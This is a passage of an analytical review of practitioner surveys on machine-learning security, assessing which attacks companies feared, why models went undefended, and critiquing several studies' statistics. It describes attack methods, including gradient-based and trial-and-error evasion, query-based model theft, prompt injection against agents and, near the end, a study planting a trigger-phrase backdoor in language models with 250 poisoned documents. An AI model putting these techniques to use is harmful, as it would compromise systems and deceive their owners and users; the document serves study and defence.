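*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) drew the same contrast soon after the survey appeared. It noted that researchers had studied evasion extensively in images, speech and cybersecurity, while companies saw poisoning as potentially the most dangerous threat to their ML systems. Academic interest in evasion continued after the survey. Carlini's collection had 13,697 entries by the time it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

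Evasion may have been easier to study. A researcher can download a trained image classifier and spend an afternoon looking for changes that fool it, whereas a poisoning experiment means retraining the model for each attempt. Companies may also have defined evasion more narrowly than researchers did. Criminals have always adjusted their behavior to get past fraud checks and virus scanners, so a security chief might regard this as ordinary crime and take "adversarial examples" to mean only strange noise added to pictures. If so, the two votes for adversarial examples understate how much companies worried about evasion.

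### What the ranking supports

Other researchers began citing the ranking within months. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, called poisoning practitioners' "number one concern". This is fair, since poisoning was chosen most often, but it leaves out that about two thirds of the choices went to other attacks.

Just after citing the survey, *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) called poisoning, model stealing and model inversion "the three most common attacks reported in practice". Those are the first three rows of the survey's table, but respondents had named the attack that would affect them most, which could be one they had never seen. They were not asked how often any of the attacks happened.

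The safest conclusion is that these organizations worried less about evasion, in which an attacker alters a model's inputs, than about what went into building their models and what could leak out of them. Only two chose evasion, however the categories are drawn. In a random sample, that would put the share of organizations choosing it between about 2 and 23 percent. Poisoning was the most popular answer, but the ranking doesn't show that companies worried more about it than about model theft, and would be a poor guide to dividing a security budget between the two.

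## Did later studies of practitioners find the same?

Later questionnaires also found that many practitioners knew little about attacks on ML systems and had few defenses designed against them. They give weaker support to the 2020 survey's findings about which attacks matter most. Their percentages are shares of individuals, whereas the 2020 survey counted organizations.

### A questionnaire from the same year

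*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) is the nearest thing to a check on the Microsoft interviews. It reports an online questionnaire that ran from July to October 2020, within months of those interviews. In a pilot, the researchers had asked 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students to describe, in their own words, the threats and defenses they knew. They used the answers to compile a list of four attacks and 14 defenses to ask about. The attacks were poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation (imitating someone's data records to gain access). The list did not include model theft, the second most common choice in the Microsoft survey.

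The researchers advertised the main questionnaire on their institutions' websites and in ML groups on Reddit and LinkedIn. Of the 1,471 people who clicked the link, 94 finished, and removing the students left 83 respondents. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes the study as interviews with 72 participants.

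Twenty-four percent of the respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks, even though the questionnaire described each one in case they knew it by another name. More than half had heard of each attack, but only 10 to 20 percent had done anything to prevent it. The paper's text says that these 10 to 20 percent had "implemented an attack", which must be a slip, because the question was about preventing attacks.

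Boenisch and colleagues considered the 24 percent consistent with the 2020 survey, in which only five of 28 organizations had a working knowledge of adversarial attacks. The two results agree only loosely, because many people who have heard of poisoning don't know how to look for it in their own training data.

The paper also gives each respondent an awareness score from 0 to 1, based on 13 of the 18 questions about attacks and defenses. The least aware respondent gets 0 and the most aware gets 1, so a group of 83 world experts would also have scores from 0 to 1. The median of 0.39 therefore can't show that awareness is relatively low, as the researchers describe it. The number of respondents who had never heard of the attacks is much better evidence.

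The score can still be used to compare respondents. Those with more years of ML experience scored higher (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who built their own models rather than only applying ready-made libraries. Academic degrees, company size and respondents' opinions of how important security was had no statistically significant effect. Sixty-five percent called security important or very important, but they were hardly more aware than the rest (a correlation of 0.07). This resembles the 2020 survey, where all 28 organizations said that AI security mattered but few had done much about it.

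The respondents' defenses were mostly conventional. Up to half had used measures such as access control or the removal of suspicious training data. Far fewer had used adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it can resist them. The researchers also listed eight free code libraries for private or secure ML, and only TensorFlow Privacy was familiar to about half of the respondents. One person relied on Google and Amazon to train and store models and hoped that "their default security support is enough". Cloud customers had told the Microsoft interviewers much the same.

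Only 38 of the 83 respondents listed industry as a field of work, while 48 listed academic research; they could choose more than one. The person quoted in the paper's title had never thought about security "mainly because they are research oriented rather than production oriented systems", which is a reasonable explanation. But people who finish an unpaid questionnaire about ML security are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues are, so the sample may make practitioners look better informed than they were.

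### 139 practitioners on attacks and defenses

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* surveyed a larger group anonymously and asked about actual incidents. The researchers first recruited from their own contacts, then sent direct messages to members of online communities for ML practitioners. One community was for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library for testing and defending models, which may help explain why 40 of the 139 respondents reported knowledge of adversarial ML. As many as 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience.

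In the questionnaire, the researchers first asked respondents for the most pressing security challenges in their AI work, before naming any attack. They sorted the answers by theme and counted 52 mentions of data problems, such as leaks, 35 of conventional security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system, and 21 of adversarial ML. Only seven mentions were of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model theft. This supports the 2020 finding that conventional security came first and suggests that people worry about poisoning mainly when someone brings it up.

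Twenty-four respondents (17 percent) said that they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. The researchers asked them to describe the worst case:

| What they described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to ML | 6 |
| Conventional attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

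Even the five ML cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents didn't think were intentional. In the third, job applicants spammed a system to improve their chances. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, which was the best documented, a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. At most three of the 139 respondents, or about 2 percent, described something that looks like a deliberate attack on an ML system. The 17 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how common such attacks were, although some of the nine unclear answers might also have described attacks.

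Half of respondents rated their risk of attack over the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17 percent rated it as high or very high.

#### Which attacks they found relevant

The respondents then read short descriptions of five real attacks and a made-up one, and rated how relevant each was to their work. The average ratings were 2.37 for poisoning, 1.99 for evasion, 1.76 for backdoors, and 1.71 for both membership inference and model theft. The questionnaire presented the attacks in the same order. The researchers had been unable to randomize it, and suspected that poisoning scored highest because respondents got tired.

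There is good evidence that respondents tired as the survey went on. The number who explained their rating fell from 120 for poisoning to 103 for evasion, 90 for membership inference and 85 for model theft. The averages also include people who gave no rating. The researchers evidently coded a missing rating as a low number, since the made-up attack averaged 0.26 and the lowest real rating appears to have been 1. An attack near the end of the list could therefore get a lower average just because more people had stopped answering.

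Among those who did explain their rating, 58 percent considered poisoning relevant, compared with 53 percent for model theft, 52 percent for evasion and 50 percent for membership inference. Poisoning still ranked first, but chance could easily produce that margin, and model theft moved from joint last to second.

Respondents who worried about poisoning often said that it was relevant to their application, or that it would make their models less accurate or less safe. Twenty-one answers about membership inference mentioned the resulting data breach, making it the most common reason given for any attack. Some respondents feared that model theft would give their work to a competitor, while others thought a stolen copy would soon be worthless because they replaced their models so often.

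Those who dismissed an attack usually had a specific reason too. For poisoning, the most common reason was that outsiders couldn't access the training data. One respondent's data, for example, came from clinical studies that the organization ran itself. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) similarly suggests that the low to medium concern among practitioners in general may reflect how little access outsiders have to models in practice. If so, some of the organizations that looked unprepared in 2020 may have had less need to prepare.

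But ignorance probably played a part too. The 40 respondents who reported knowledge of adversarial ML rated every real attack as more relevant than the other respondents did. Their average for model theft, for example, was 2.35, compared with 1.44 for the rest. A questionnaire given once can't show whether learning about the attacks makes people worry or whether people with exposed systems are more likely to learn about them.

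#### What predicted having defenses

Respondents also reported which of seven kinds of security measure their organization had in place, including documentation, incident response and security testing. They reported more of these if they had experienced a circumvention, expected an attack, or worked for an organization that had been running ML models for longer. The number of employees made no detectable difference.

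The obvious explanation is that organizations protect themselves after something goes wrong. Organizations with good monitoring could also be noticing incidents that others miss. Because documentation counted as a measure, an organization could have several measures but no defense against poisoning or evasion.

Knowledge of adversarial ML was also associated with more measures, an average of 3.5 compared with 2.7. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. The main text gives a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) of 0.0024. The appendix gives 0.05, right at the usual cutoff, and the test statistic reported there matches that value.

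### Twelve professionals and six significance tests

Kakkad and colleagues published their study in February 2026, but it does not measure how prepared practitioners were that year. They recruited through posters at a Women in Cybersecurity conference in March 2023 and a message board for university alumni. Of the 24 people who responded, they selected 12 who worked in ML or security.

Five of the 12 had come across a security vulnerability in an ML project, though not necessarily an attack. The researchers asked the eight who had worked with neural networks what an attacker could do to one. Poisoning again came first, with five choosing it, while two chose altering the input and one chose reverse engineering the model.

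The study's main claim is that professionals' concern about adversarial ML depends on their background. The researchers tested this by comparing six kinds of background with the answers to one question. They call those answers "concern", but the options in the appendix run from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant", which fits a question about how relevant security is to ML. Someone could consider security extremely relevant without being worried about it.

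The researchers used Fisher's exact test, a sensible choice for such a small sample. Their data on security education show how it works. Four of the 12 participants called security extremely relevant, seven moderately relevant and one just relevant. Seven of the 12 had some education in security, and of those seven, one chose the top rating and six chose the second. If education had nothing to do with the ratings, the chance of exactly this split would be

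C(4,1) × C(7,6) × C(1,0) / C(12,7) = 28/792 ≈ 0.035,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The paper reports this 0.035 as its measure of significance. But a p-value must also include every other split that is as unlikely as the observed one or more so. Three others qualify, and adding them gives (28 + 21 + 7 + 1)/792, or about 0.07. This is no longer below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

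The same mistake affects all six tests, and three of the printed values also don't match the paper's own formula. Recalculating from the tables in its appendix gives the following.

| Background | Value printed in the paper | Value from the paper's formula | Correct p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Work experience in ML | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Work experience in privacy | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
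| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in ML | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

The data show no significant relationship between the ratings and either education or work experience in privacy. The paper's text and its table of results both report that education was related to the ratings and that work experience was not.

Running six tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.008. Of the printed values, only the 0.001 for privacy education would remain significant, and that is the one furthest from what the formula gives. With the correct p-values, none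 of the six is significant even before the correction.

Only one of the seven participants with security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without it. This difference is in the opposite direction to Kakkad and colleagues' conclusion that people with a security background are more likely to think about security in ML. With only 12 participants, it is probably due to chance too.

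### Language models and agents

By 2025, practitioners had different systems to protect because companies were building products on large language models and starting to use agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as editing files or running code. These systems are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads so that the model follows them. The 2020 survey couldn't show whether practitioners worried about prompt injection, because it wasn't one of the eleven attacks the survey covered.

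Prompt injection now tops the best-known list of practitioners' concerns, the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, published the third version of the list in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although recorded incidents were relatively few. Because the list comes from a community of volunteers rather than a sample of practitioners, it can't show what share of practitioners hold this view.

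In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report*, 15 percent of respondents reported a security incident involving generative AI in the past year, most often prompt injection, leaked data or biased output. Lakera sells protection against such incidents, and many people wouldn't count biased output as a security incident. The 15 percent is close to the 17 percent who reported circumventions in the 2022 questionnaire, but the similarity means little because both figures depend heavily on what respondents counted.

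Academic researchers have begun to study people who work with agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how they approve an agent's actions. The researchers recruited 124 of them through online communities and 79 through Prolific, a service that supplies paid survey participants. Of the respondents, 49 percent worked on projects with sensitive data, 52 percent on projects with confidential code, and 38 percent on production systems. Many therefore had something to lose if a hidden instruction misled their agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combines interviews with a short survey to study how software practitioners decide whether to give an agent permission to act.

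A smaller study is more closely related to the Security Development Lifecycle, which the 2020 survey used as its standard. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), seven developers at one company reviewed three threat-modeling methods applied to a system that used generative AI. They judged, among other things, whether each method had revealed threats they would otherwise have missed. With seven participants from one company, the study can help show whether a method is usable, but not how many companies use such methods.

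These studies cover deciding what a semi-independent program is allowed to do, a job that hardly existed in 2020. They don't measure whether more practitioners now know about poisoning or can defend a model against it.

### Comparing the studies

| When | Study | Who answered | How many | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2020 | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Organizations, mostly large | 28 | Whether they secured their ML systems | 22 of 25 usable answers were "no" |
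| July to October 2020 | Boenisch and colleagues | ML practitioners, mostly in Europe | 83 | Whether they had heard of four attacks | 24% had heard of none |
| Published 2022 | *Machine Learning Security in Industry* | ML practitioners, some of them academics | 139 | Whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems | 17% said yes, and 4% described an ML attack |
| About 2023 | Kakkad and colleagues | Security and ML professionals | 12 | Whether they had met a security vulnerability in an ML project | 5 said yes |
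| Published 2026 | *From Delegation to Action Approval* | Users of coding agents | 203 | What kinds of project they worked on | 49% worked with sensitive data |

The 2020 and 2022 questionnaires support the Microsoft survey's broad picture. Respondents said security was important, but they knew conventional measures better than ML-specific ones and worried more about ordinary breaches than about attacks on models. The researchers recruited them in different ways and had no obvious product to sell, so it is less likely that Microsoft's choice of organizations or its commercial interests produced the finding.

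The evidence that poisoning is the leading worry is weaker. Poisoning came first in the 2022 questionnaire, where it was also the first attack listed, and among the eight people whom Kakkad and colleagues asked about neural networks. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, respondents were about equally familiar with the four attacks, which doesn't show how much each one worried them. Model theft fared worse in the 2022 ratings than in 2020.

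Survey results depend heavily on the options offered. A 2026 survey, summarized in *The Attack Surface* by the security company Darktrace, used broader categories than the Microsoft interviews. Exposure of sensitive data was chosen by 61 percent of respondents, and risks to a model's integrity, such as poisoning, by 34 percent. This doesn't mean that poisoning had become less of a worry since 2020, because the Microsoft list had no single option for data exposure and split that concern among several attacks.

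The figures in these studies rise over time, but they don't establish a trend because they measure different things. In the Microsoft survey, three of 25 organizations (12 percent) secured their ML systems. Later in 2020, 10 to 20 percent of individual practitioners had themselves built a defense against any given attack. By 2022, the average respondent's organization had about three of seven security measures, but that list included writing documentation. The same organization could therefore have appeared unprepared by the first measure and fairly well prepared by the third.

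## Why did organizations leave their models undefended?

Siva Kumar and colleagues attributed the missing defenses to a lack of know-how, and later interviews support this explanation. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who build ML models or prepare data for them. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defense in place.

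Organizations may also have had reasons other than ignorance. They may have judged, correctly, that attacks were too rare to worry about. Perhaps nobody had the job of stopping attacks, or the defenses researchers offered didn't suit real products. The remedy depends on the reason. Training won't help a company whose engineers already know about evasion attacks but whose model would lose too much accuracy if they defended against them.

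### Attacks imagined as break-ins

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) examines how practitioners picture these attacks. It is the published version of *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2021 study of 15 people at small European companies. Each participant described an ML project, drew its workflow on a shared digital whiteboard and discussed where an attacker could do damage. The interviewers then described particular attacks, chosen with the help of Microsoft's survey, and asked how each would work against the project. The paper says the interviews took place from April to July 2019, but the year must be a mistake, probably for 2020, because the paper also says that the COVID-19 pandemic forced the interviewers to work remotely.

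Evasion, membership inference and poisoning need only a normal user's access, but participants tended to mistake attacks on a model for ordinary computer break-ins. One said that evasion would require knowing "which keys we use". Another thought that membership inference required logging in to the company's computer. A third, asked about backdoors, thought of malicious Python modules, and a participant at a retail company believed that poisoning a model would require getting through Google's cloud infrastructure. This confusion helps explain how a company could take security seriously and still leave its models undefended.

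Training may not clear up this confusion. Only the participant at the retail company reported completing lectures on adversarial ML. Another, who reported no security training, correctly explained that somebody could send in 100,000 images, collect the results and build a copy of the model. These are only two people, but their answers are a reason not to treat a course certificate as proof of understanding.

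Participants also found attacks on models less plausible than ordinary hacking. Seven of the 15 doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to carry them out. One, who worked in health care, couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model.

Their drawings differed from the usual picture in research papers, where the attacker faces a single model. Eleven participants laid out their project as a sequence of steps, six described several models or workflows, and five showed the ML part inside a larger product. This wider view can reveal protections outside the model, such as an employee who checks doubtful cases, that a test of the model alone would miss. But some participants took such a wide view that they couldn't name a specific threat. When asked who might attack and how, one answered, "It's like everywhere. Internal threats, external threats."

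Some of the companies had defenses they didn't recognize. Eight participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study mentioned measures that make attacks on a model harder, often adopted for other reasons. Three used models whose decisions people could inspect, for example, but only one did so for protection. The study didn't test whether these measures worked, and some could backfire. One participant's company sent uncertain cases back for retraining, which can correct a model that someone has fooled but also gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data. Still, some organizations that told Microsoft they didn't secure their ML systems may have had a little more protection than they realized.

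### Nobody asked for it

Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. Their advertisement didn't mention security, so they avoided a problem with the earlier questionnaires, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. But freelancers may know little about what a client's security staff do.

Participants learned what their projects, employers or degree programs required, which rarely included attacks on ML. One described company security training as advice against leaving passwords on a sticky note. Another had earned security certificates to reassure large clients, but the researchers knew of none that covered adversarial ML. Three participants had come across the subject at university and could each name a threat, but none of them could describe a concrete defense.

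The exception was a data scientist in military intelligence, who said of such attacks that "we see it all the time" and had expert colleagues to consult. The data scientist said the subject "sounds like a boogeyman" to many other engineers. People learn about these attacks when their opponents use them, so ignorance may partly be a result of rarity. This makes the two explanations hard to separate, because a lack of incidents could both keep engineers ignorant and give them a good excuse for it.

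Participants also had trouble judging their own risk. One worked for a company that let clients query its models over the internet, yet wrongly thought that attackers could use adversarial examples only after breaking into the company's internal systems. Only one of the 21 had tested a model against deliberate attacks before release, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards. Another participant offered colleagues "a treat if you can break the model", which is a good way to find inputs that the developers forgot but is unlikely to find the calculated changes that researchers use.

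### Whose job was it?

When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting models, participants named the security programmers, the web developers, the IT department or the company's owner. One said there was "no person as such". A data scientist at a bank had never worked on a project with the information security team. Four of the 15 people in the European interviews also passed the responsibility to someone else, such as a client or another team, much as cloud customers in the Microsoft survey relied on their providers.

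The divisions matter for attacks such as backdoors, which an attacker can plant while a company is collecting data but which cause harm only when the finished model receives an input containing the trigger. Several data scientists told the interviewers that they didn't know how colleagues gathered or checked the data, and an engineer who gathered data didn't know what the models required, so neither group could have traced a backdoor from beginning to end.

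Yet unclear responsibility can't be the whole explanation. Every organization in the Microsoft survey had someone in charge of building models and someone in charge of security, but most were still undefended. Assigning one of them to protect the models would have helped only if that person also had time, money and a defense worth using. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study estimated that proper protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and cost millions of dollars a year.

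### Defenses that cost accuracy

The best-tested defenses against evasion require more computing or make a model less accurate, whether or not anyone attacks it. The NIST terminology report by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) identifies three kinds that have held up. Adversarial training takes a lot of computing and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Randomized smoothing runs the model on noisy versions of an input and takes the most likely answer. It gives a mathematical guarantee, but typically for only some inputs, and it also reduces accuracy. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no small change to an input can alter the answer, and it takes a lot of computing.

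If a bank's fraud filter scores a million payments a day, a more robust version that makes one extra mistake per thousand would wrongly block or approve another 1,000 payments daily. A participant who forecast economic trends for a government finance department told Mink and colleagues that a bank wouldn't accept such a loss of accuracy, so "the security guys" would have to adapt instead. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project.

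Companies had reason to doubt that these sacrifices would be worthwhile, because researchers have broken many published defenses. According to NIST, one group bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and another defeated 13 proposed defenses.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a paper from IBM Research, blames the lack of defenses partly on researchers' common assumption that an attacker can get past any protection outside the model. Under that assumption, a new defense must be part of the model and nearly perfect, which rules out much of what a security team would normally do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) likewise criticizes earlier work for overlooking changes to the larger system and a manager's option of accepting the risk.

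Facebook's spam filter shows what such protection can look like. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents it as one of three industry case studies. The filter's first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that depend on sending many queries. Every layer mixes ML with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond at once, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped. A researcher who downloaded only the last model and fooled it would have beaten one part of the system.

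A company without Facebook's resources can still limit how many queries each customer sends. So although the lack of a suitable defense is a good explanation for why few companies made their models robust, it doesn't explain well why companies did nothing at all. Ignorance seems to explain more of the inaction. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of any tool for defending a model, although the 2020 survey had already cited free libraries for testing models.

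### How much can an outsider reach?

A company has less to defend if outsiders can't reach its models or data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) provides the best evidence on this point. It reports a survey of 271 AI practitioners between April and July 2023, of whom 201 answered every question. The practitioners described what an outsider could see or change, and the paper compares their answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

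Only about 4 percent of respondents described a system where an outsider could carry out white-box evasion, which requires knowing the model's internal parameters. About 35 percent described one where an outsider could attempt black-box evasion, which requires only sending inputs and seeing outputs. Black-box attacks usually work by trial and error, so the number of inputs an attacker can send also matters.

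| Queries an outsider could send | Respondents | Evasion papers needing this many | Model theft papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | | |
| No answer | 19.1% | | |

The researchers emphasize that most papers study a middle range of query limits that hardly any respondents reported. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because a system that allows unlimited queries also allows 500. At least 24 percent of respondents, the total for the three highest ranges, had systems that would allow an attack needing up to 1,000 queries. But 52 percent allowed no queries or fewer than 100, which would stop most published attacks.

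For poisoning, about 72 percent of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, and about 7 percent said the data was public. Of 16 poisoning papers the researchers compared, in 13 the attack altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data. Some companies with private datasets had collected part of them from public sources, which gives an attacker an indirect route. That route is still hard, because if half of a dataset came from the internet, an attacker who wanted to alter 10 percent of the whole would have to control a fifth of the public part.

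Restricting access to data doesn't protect a company that starts from someone else's model. Nearly half of the respondents took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data, so a supplier could pass on a backdoor without seeing that data.

The researchers concluded that all six attacks they studied were possible in practice, and that the small share of exposed systems might help explain why so few incidents were known. But respondents could describe only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater.

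The survey also gives reason to doubt that companies had chosen to be less exposed. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no statistically significant relationship with how much access outsiders had to their models. The researchers suggest that other factors, such as the business model, determine that access. A company that forecasts its own sales has no reason to let strangers query the model, whether or not its staff have heard of evasion attacks. Such a company may be safe without having weighed and accepted the risk.

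### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Most academic evasion attacks rely on a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. In a simple version, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker changes an input *x* to

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)),

where *y* is the correct answer, *L* is the model's error and ε limits how much each part of the input can change. With an image, this means making each pixel a tiny bit lighter or darker, whichever increases the error. An exact calculation requires the model's parameters. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient through queries, or build a substitute model and calculate it there.

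Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, argue that real attackers use simpler tactics, and that security practitioners "have not prioritized adversarial ML defenses" as a result. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where some people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. The group searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector in daily use.

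The detector combined several models that examine different aspects of a web page's image, and it sent uncertain cases to human analysts. According to NIST, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples. The phishers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. These can work because a detector that recognizes a bank by its logo may fail when the logo is missing or distorted. The researchers' slides from February 2023 list 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022 alone. The smaller number may cover only those that turned out to be phishing, but neither source explains the difference.

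The 100 examples do not imply an attack rate of about 2 percent. The slides explain that most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data, and that the researchers then examined a small subset of the rest. Because the analysts received only pages the detector was uncertain about, they would never have seen a page whose phisher had used gradients well enough to make the detector confidently call it harmless. The case is good evidence that criminals use simple tricks against ML systems and that these tricks sometimes confuse a modern detector, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more advanced. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this on one of their last slides, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to their own question.

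Their third case study suggests why a criminal might not use gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so using fewer queries did not save time. Time may matter more than queries to a criminal who pays for labor. A phishing page must also deceive its victims, so *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, examines how people perceive such pages.

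### Was it reasonable to wait?

The security analyst who called adversarial ML "futuristic" could have defended putting phishing first with simple arithmetic. A defense is worth buying when

*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*,

where *C* is its cost, *L* is the loss from a successful attack, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of that loss without and with the defense. Suppose a $100,000 program cuts the chance of a $5 million loss to phishing from 30 to 20 percent. It saves $500,000 on average. A $1 million project that cuts the chance of an equally large loss through the fraud filter from 2 to 1 percent saves only $50,000. With numbers anything like these, the analyst should deal with phishing first.

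*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) supports this view for ML-based network intrusion detection. It notes that a real attacker can't see the gradients of a deployed detector, and that companies don't build such detectors for outsiders to query. Features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them as freely as pixels. The paper concludes that most defenses against gradient attacks bring a low return there for a high cost. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, so it adds no independent evidence about what attackers do.

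The 2 percent in the analyst's calculation is hard to estimate, because an organization normally estimates such a chance from past incidents and can't count those it doesn't notice. If a company suffers *n* attacks in a year and has a chance *d* of noticing each one, the chance that it notices none is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With four attacks and a 5 percent chance of noticing each, the company has an 81 percent chance of a clean record. With a 90 percent chance of noticing each, that would fall to one in 10,000. None of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored models for attacks, so their lack of known incidents is weak evidence of how many attacks occurred. The researchers warned that reported attacks may understate the true number.

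In the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, one participant worked on a product where users could upload images, and dismissed poisoning because the company had "not observed that much yet". Another worked at a cybersecurity company that relied on "monitoring and vigilance", and had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems with partly automated fraud. The second company probably attracted more criminals, but it was also looking for them. Even this participant hadn't seen attackers use systematic, scientific methods.

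Poor monitoring matters less when the damage is obvious. A bank will notice if its fraud losses double, even if it takes months to find the cause. But it may never notice that a competitor has copied its fraud model, or that someone has worked out which customers were in the training data, because the model keeps working as before. The evidence of these attacks would be in the query log, which the bank may not keep or read. The absence of known incidents is therefore least reassuring for model theft and privacy attacks, which together received 13 of the 29 choices in Microsoft's survey.

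A company could be right that nobody will use the mathematics in research papers against it, and a patient attacker could still evade its model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not compute gradients, but describes how one could use random trial and error instead. The attacker makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever version brings the detector closest to a mistake, and repeats. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, only a way to measure progress.

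Whether a company could reasonably ignore these attacks probably depended on how much access outsiders had. In the 2023 survey of access, about 25 percent of respondents said that outsiders couldn't reach the data or the model, send inputs, or see outputs. Most of them were probably reasonable to ignore the attacks, even if they had never thought about it, although those who had built on someone else's model should have checked where it came from. About 33 percent let outsiders send inputs and see the results, and they had much less excuse for not looking into the attacks. They could have started without retraining their models or spending millions of dollars on experts. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study already compared current data with data from a month earlier to see whether it was changing. The same comparison might catch a clumsy attempt at poisoning if someone considers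 an attacker as a possible cause.

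## Have the attacks they feared come about?

Some of the attacks they feared have happened. AI companies now report that competitors have sent their models well over a hundred million queries to copy them, so the fear of model theft has come true for at least one kind of business. Poisoning, the most common choice in the Microsoft survey, has become easier in the laboratory, but few attacks on real systems are known. Only two organizations chose evasion, but a single company has faced tens of thousands of recorded attempts. Prompt injection, which tops the best-known list of risks for applications built on language models, wasn't among the survey's eleven attacks.

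| Attack | What researchers have shown | What real attackers are known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and backdoors | 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a small language model | A few attempts, all on systems that kept learning from outsiders |
| Model theft | Copies of simple commercial models within minutes | Campaigns of millions of queries, according to the AI companies affected |
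| Privacy attacks | Reconstruction of private training data | No case in NIST's review |
| Evasion | Many methods, most of them mathematical | Masks, wigs, deepfakes and cropped images |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampering that changes how a model behaves | Mostly ordinary malware in packages and model files |
| Prompt injection | Theft of data through an office assistant | Some criminal use, with few published details |

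### Poisoning with 250 documents

Researchers who studied poisoning of language models used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. A model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To control 0.1 percent of them, an attacker would need to plant about 150,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each.

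*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice the normal amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

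To measure this, they used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens it is

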